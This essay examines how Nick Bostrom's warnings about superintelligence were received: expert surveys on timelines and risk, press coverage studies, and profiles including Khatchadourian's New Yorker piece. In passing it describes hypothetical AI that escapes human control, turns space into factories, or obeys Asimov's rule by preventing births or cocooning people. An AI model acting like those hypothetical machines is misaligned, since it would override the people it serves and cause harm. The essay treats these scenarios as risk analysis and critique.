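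Conitzer had a grant from Musk's safety programme, but his sympathies were divided. AI researchers had twice made extravagant promises and lost their funding, he explained, so they had learned to avoid anything that looked like hype. They were tired of pictures from *The Terminator* beside every other article about AI. Yet most of them had also dismissed the work that led to deep learning, the technique behind the advances of the previous few years. They were bad at predicting their own subject even a few years ahead, and Conitzer took this as a reason for them not to be complacent.

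In 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller had sent a questionnaire to four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in conferences on "artificial general intelligence", members of a Greek AI association, and the hundred most cited authors in the field. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median estimates for when it would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of existing were 2022, 2040 and 2075. They asked separately how good or bad the result would be for humanity in the long run.

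The sample was weak because 72 of the 170 people who replied came from conferences on artificial general intelligence, where attendees were likely to be enthusiastic, and only 29 were among the most cited authors. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of the people who hadn't answered and got three more replies, too few to show whether the sample was biased.

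In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its fellows a single question for Etzioni. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the fellows read Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and said when they thought "we will achieve" it.

| | Müller and Bostrom, all groups | Müller and Bostrom, most cited authors | Etzioni |
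|---|---|---|---|
| People asked | 549 | 100 | 193 |
| Replies | 170 (31%) | 29 (29%) | 80 (41%) |
| When? | Even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 | Even odds by 2050 | Superintelligence within 10 years: 0%; in 10 to 25 years: 7.5%; in more than 25 years: 67.5%; never: 25% |
| Average chance of a bad outcome | 13% "on balance bad", 18% "existential catastrophe" | 13% and 8% | Not asked |

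In September 2016 Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". AI Impacts lists the article under a milder title, which says that most experts think AI "isn't as much of a threat as you might think".

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey. Etzioni considered 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so he had counted Russell among the experts who saw no threat. Bostrom would have been counted in the same group, since he thought the dates in his own survey were, if anything, too early. Dafoe and Russell asked whether people should also ignore climate change because its worst effects are decades away.

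Their logic was right, because the chance of a catastrophe is the chance that superintelligence arrives multiplied by the chance that it is catastrophic if it does, and Etzioni had asked only about the arrival. Someone who expected superintelligence in 2060 would tick the same box whether they thought it harmless or almost certainly fatal. Only the quarter who answered "never" gave an answer that ruled out the danger.

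The two surveys don't conflict on timing either. A typical member of Müller and Bostrom's most cited group expected human-level machines around 2050 and saw only an even chance of superintelligence within the next thirty years. That person would also answer "more than 25 years" to Etzioni's question. Etzioni's figures were still useful evidence against the claim that most experts thought superintelligence was imminent, but Bostrom had never made that claim.

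Dafoe and Russell added that more than half of the most cited authors saw at least a 15 per cent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. This is correct, but the group had 29 people, who on average also gave a 60 per cent chance to a good outcome. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), based on another survey of researchers in 2016, reports a median of 5 per cent for an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Half of those asked thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably wrong. Many researchers evidently doubted Bostrom's mechanism but still put the chance of disaster well above zero.

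All of these dates now look late. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November 2026 forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed down. They mean AI so good that a company would choose it, with no human researchers, over a team of the world's best researchers without AI. That is not quite superintelligence in every field, but it is the step that is supposed to set off the explosion. 2027 falls in Etzioni's bracket of 10 to 25 years, which six of his 80 respondents chose, and is 13 years before the median in Müller and Bostrom's survey. Bostrom had thought that median too early, so if the forecast holds, he was wrong in the same direction as his critics. The forecasters relied on an estimate by the evaluator METR that one leading company, Anthropic, was making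 progress about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up due to AI itself. This is close to the kind of test Dietterich had asked for, and it counts against Geist's view that diminishing returns would prevent a sudden rise.

### Counting the coverage

Etzioni replied to Dafoe and Russell on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous colleague who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. By then researchers had begun to measure newspaper coverage of AI in general.

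Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched every article *The New York Times* published from January 1986 to mid-2016, more than three million in total. (Horvitz is the Microsoft scientist whom journalists often quoted as a sceptic.) They extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and paid three people to read each one, rate how optimistic it was and mark which hopes and fears from a list it expressed. The listed fears included "loss of control", with Skynet as an example.

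Articles mentioning AI became much more common from late 2009, nearly five years before Bostrom's book. Throughout the thirty years that Fast and Horvitz studied, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by about two or three to one. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control rose to more than three times its 1980s level, and "doomsday" was among the keywords most closely tied to AI between 2010 and 2015. But Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of losing control in the whole period.

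The count put a paragraph in a category if even one reader marked it, a rule that produced about one false alarm in five when Fast and Horvitz checked it on military uses of AI. The method also can't distinguish a writer who shares a fear from one who quotes Musk to mock him. The data come from one newspaper, though comments on Reddit showed a similar rise. The data also can't isolate the effect of Bostrom's book.

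Studies of other publications reached different conclusions. According to the summary in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024), one found an increasingly critical tone in *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*, while another found that most AI news between 1956 and 2018 was positive. A third, of five American newspapers from 2009 to 2018, found that AI stories were usually about business and technology.

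## What did the New Yorker profile do differently?

Khatchadourian's profile went online on 16 November 2015, about a month after Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee on the dangers of future technologies. The account below relies on blog posts, a newsletter and a later book chapter, whose writers quoted or summarised the passages that interested them. These sources show what Khatchadourian included more reliably than what he left out.

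### A library book and a jet plane

The longest of these quotations, in Afflictor's *Courage And Spiritual Nobility Are No Match For Machines*, is about Bostrom's youth. He was an only child, grew up as Niklas Boström in Helsingborg in southern Sweden, and hated school. In 1989 he came across an anthology of nineteenth-century German philosophy in a library. He read it in a forest clearing where he used to write poetry, and suddenly felt he saw how much a person could learn and achieve. He couldn't describe the experience to Khatchadourian in words, so he sent a photograph of "The First Day", an oil painting he had made soon afterwards. He then insisted on finishing school from home, passed special exams in ten weeks, and grew distant from his old friends.

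When Bostrom was a graduate student in Stockholm, his adviser wrote "not clear" all over his papers and offered almost no other feedback. In 1995 he wrote a poem saying goodbye to his younger self. In it, a brave general oversleeps, finds that his army has left without him and gallops after it, then sees a jet cross the sky and realises that he is obsolete.

The poem is a good find because it briefly expresses the book's worry almost twenty years before the book appeared. Biography of this kind can also mislead, because a reader who learns that an intense, isolated teenager grew up to warn about the end of humanity may attribute the warning to temperament. The forest and the poem help explain why Bostrom looked for such dangers before most people did, but they have no bearing on whether a machine could improve itself as fast as he feared.

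### Extinction as an insurance problem

Khatchadourian dated Bostrom's interest in extinction to the 1990s. In a passage quoted in the Future of Life Institute post *From The New Yorker* (Conn, 2015), he wrote that Bostrom did not think doomsday was imminent and was interested in risk the way an insurance agent is. Bostrom's argument, as Khatchadourian reported it, was that however improbable extinction may be, its consequences are "near-infinitely bad", so even the tiniest step towards preventing it is "near-infinitely valuable".

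The first part of this usefully corrects the magazine's own headline, but the second part is too imprecise. Bostrom's 2013 calculation used large but finite numbers, and with finite numbers a big reduction in risk is worth more than a small one. If the loss were infinite, multiplying it by one in ten or by one in a billion would give the same answer, and the method could not help anyone choose between asteroids and AI. Khatchadourian presumably meant "enormous", but the complaint that this reasoning could justify anything applies more strongly to his wording than to Bostrom's paper.

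Insurers also work from records of past fires and deaths, but no such record exists for extinction. As Bostrom told Thornhill, "we have never, so far, permanently destroyed the entire future".

The absence of visible aliens is one of the few substitutes. Life seems to have many opportunities to arise in the universe, yet nobody has seen a sign of it beyond Earth. One explanation is a "great filter", a step that almost no form of life gets past. Conn reports that Bostrom fears this step may be surviving one's own technology.

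An example with invented numbers shows why the position of the filter matters. Suppose a billion planets are near enough for us to notice a spacefaring civilisation on any of them, and we notice none. The chance that a planet develops from bare rock to such a civilisation is then probably not much above one in a billion. That chance is the chance of reaching our present stage multiplied by the chance of becoming spacefaring from there. If only one planet in a billion reaches our stage, that alone explains why we notice none, and our prospects may be good. If one in a thousand does, a civilisation like ours has only about a one-in-a-million chance of becoming spacefaring.

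This is a reason to worry about extinction in general, but it is poor evidence about AI. Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, quotes an early paper in which Bostrom's paper-clip machine goes beyond the Earth and converts "increasing portions of space" into factories. If machines regularly destroyed their makers and then behaved like that, the sky ought to be full of conspicuous machines. A filter ahead of us is more likely to be something that leaves nothing behind. Or there may be no filter, and other civilisations do not spread into space.

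Khatchadourian also explained why Bostrom thinks the distant future may be easier to predict than the near future. It may be hard to predict where a traveller will be an hour after she sets off, but easy to predict that she will have arrived after five. Bostrom's general claim, which he calls the "technological completion conjecture", is that people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops.

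The conjecture fits Bostrom's view that it was pointless to ask whether people should stop building AI. It is less gloomy than it sounds, though, because a reliable way to control a superintelligence, if one is possible, would presumably be among those capabilities. The conjecture doesn't settle whether the means of control would come before the superintelligence, which was the one-eyed sparrow's worry.

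According to Conn, Khatchadourian described how Bostrom had set out to write about every existential risk, natural and man-made, but the chapter on AI began to take over. Khatchadourian also reported on the Puerto Rico conference, presumably from what participants told him, since it was closed to reporters.

### Hinton's answer

The best scene in the published excerpts, quoted in New Savanna's *Horikoshi among us today* (2015), takes place at a Royal Society conference. The keynote speaker was Geoffrey Hinton, a central figure in the development of deep learning who then worked at Google. As the meeting wound down, Khatchadourian saw Hinton talking to Bostrom in a crowd of researchers. Hinton did not expect AI before 2070 and said he was in the camp that was "hopeless". Bostrom asked whether he meant that it would not be a force for good, and Hinton replied that political systems would use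 it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". This reminded Khatchadourian of Robert Oppenheimer, who said of the atomic bomb that scientists who see something "technically sweet" go ahead and argue about the consequences later.

Hinton is hard to place in the dispute between Bostrom and the sceptics. He expected advanced AI about as late as the sceptics did, but he also expected it to do harm, through governments rather than through a machine its makers could not control. Solving the control problem would not prevent that harm and might make it worse, since a government bent on terrorising people would want a machine that did exactly what it was told. His last answer supports Bostrom on one point. If a leading scientist can expect his work to do harm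 and carry on because it is interesting, appeals to stop are unlikely to work. This is a single remark made at the end of a conference, but it would have been hard to capture in a survey.

The blogger at New Savanna compared Hinton to Horikoshi, who presumably found his own work, building planes, "technically sweet" too. The blogger also said Bostrom was wrong about the prospects of superintelligent machines, but called that "another issue" and gave no reasons.

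### Three writers meet Bostrom

Alex, a writer and researcher on architecture, met Bostrom in London in 2014 and profiled him for HOUSE, the magazine of the Soho House members' clubs. The article opens with Bostrom explaining that an all-out nuclear war would not have been the end of the world. It would have caused mass starvation, but according to the models of the time, pockets of people would have survived, and they might have repopulated the Earth. This opening is chilly, but it makes clear that an existential risk is more than a very large number of deaths.

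Alex gave Bostrom's life only a few lines, spent most of the article on the argument, and quoted no critics. He asked Bostrom about the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, by failing to act, let one come to harm. Bostrom answered that a machine might obey it by preventing anyone from being born, or by keeping everybody alive in a cocoon.

Khatchadourian also told readers that, according to the experts Bostrom had surveyed, human-level AI could well arrive within fifty to sixty years, or by roughly 2064 to 2074. That is close to the cautious end of Bostrom's survey with Vincent Müller, in which the typical respondent gave a 50% chance of it arriving by 2040. When Alex republished the profile a decade later, he recalled in a new introduction that Bostrom's dates had been reassuringly far off. Some of that reassurance may have come from the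 figure the profile used.

The introduction is more revealing than the profile. Alex remembers Bostrom as "just a tiny bit nutty" and not deeply committed to preventing the rise of AI. Bostrom had come to London to speak at Parliament, to an audience that Alex thinks included MPs looking for a technological advantage for Britain. Bostrom admitted that the best way to get one would be to invest in a very powerful computer, even though such computers would bring superintelligence closer. Alex left this out in 2014, though if he remembers it correctly, it was the most interesting thing he learned that day.

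Thornhill, writing in the *Financial Times* in 2016, paid more attention to Bostrom himself. He described the purple socks and the office lit like an Ikea showroom, and reported that Bostrom kept in touch with his wife and young child in Vancouver largely over Skype. He covered the teenage "intellectual awakening" in one sentence and left out the forest, the painting and the poem. Most of his article covered Bostrom's views and his replies to objections.

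| | Alex, HOUSE, 2014 | Khatchadourian, *The New Yorker*, 2015 | Thornhill, *Financial Times*, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biography | A few lines | Childhood, reading, painting and poetry, with scenes | A paragraph, plus his office and clothes |
| Argument | Most of the article | Extinction, alien life, long-range prediction, AI | Stakes, dates, openness, control |
| Critics | None | Hinton, face to face with Bostrom; other researchers who found his views implausible | An anonymous colleague; two camps that Bostrom describes and answers |

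Khatchadourian told far more of Bostrom's life than the other two profiles did and connected it to Bostrom's ideas. Only he watched Bostrom question a leading AI researcher face to face, whereas the Oxford sceptic in Thornhill's profile was anonymous.

Other features of the profile also appear elsewhere in the coverage. In an interview feature on the Oxford Martin School's website, James Pallister also told the story of the chapter that outgrew its book. Bostrom complained to Pallister that a "crackpot factor" had long kept academics away from the subject, and he said much the same to Khatchadourian. Thornhill and Khatchadourian both mention that Bostrom once performed stand-up comedy. Ough treats this as a legend among the institute's staff, few of whom had seen the rumoured footage. Thornhill also attended a seminar on the probability of alien life, which he found largely unfathomable,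 but he didn't explain what aliens had to do with human extinction.

### Friends, bloggers and a biographer

The newsletter item NextDraft's *Barbied Wire* put the profile next to a story about Hello Barbie, a doll that recorded children's conversations. It quoted a sentence saying that humanity risks engineering its own extinction if it does not manage the development of AI carefully. European Speakers' *Nick Bostrom speaks to The New Yorker*, a summary by a speakers' agency, left out that condition. After describing the intelligence explosion, it says that humanity "will have engineered its own extinction". The agency had a commercial reason to make Bostrom sound important, yet it also reported that many prominent researchers found his views implausible or a distraction, so the sceptics were probably hard to miss in the profile.

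Conn called the profile "highly recommended", but her recommendation is hardly independent. Bostrom sat on the Future of Life Institute's scientific advisory board, Khatchadourian had quoted its co-founder Max Tegmark, and the Puerto Rico conference was the institute's own event. To her credit, Conn told her readers all of this. A physicist who praised the profile on his blog often ran into Bostrom at conferences and enjoyed his company. The blogger Malcolm Pollack, who thought it well worth reading, had already written several posts about Bostrom's ideas. None of this makes the praise insincere, but the praise is weak evidence of how the profile struck people who came to it unconvinced.

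Afflictor, which mentions no connection with Bostrom, called Khatchadourian's profile "the best profile yet". The blogger disagreed only with Bostrom's description of himself as a cartographer rather than a polemicist, saying he was "clearly both". Khatchadourian had also sensed an argument taking shape beneath Bostrom's maps of possible futures, and perhaps a fear of being open about it. Afflictor went further and described Bostrom as an intellectual "screaming of catastrophes". The following summer Bostrom told Thornhill that the world should get on with the hard work instead of screaming.

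Ten years later, the profile had become a source for Bostrom's biographers. Ough cites it for the scene in the forest, which he compares to the conversion on the road to Damascus. He also asks whether Bostrom's warning helped bring on the danger, a question that hardly arose in 2015. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, had praised *Superintelligence* early that year, and Ough thinks it's possible that chief executives like him would have been less aware of the power of advanced AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. Ough can't test this, but it is a more uncomfortable objection than any about dates because it would apply even if Bostrom was right about everything else.

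Bostrom's website still links to the article as "New Yorker profile (old)". The link doesn't necessarily mean that he agrees with all of it, since he also includes *The Telegraph*'s "a damn hard read" among the endorsements of *Superintelligence*. The site now describes the birth of superintelligence as "presumably not very far off". Bostrom writes there that people mostly spent the years since the book "on the couch munching potato chips" when they could have used them to prepare.
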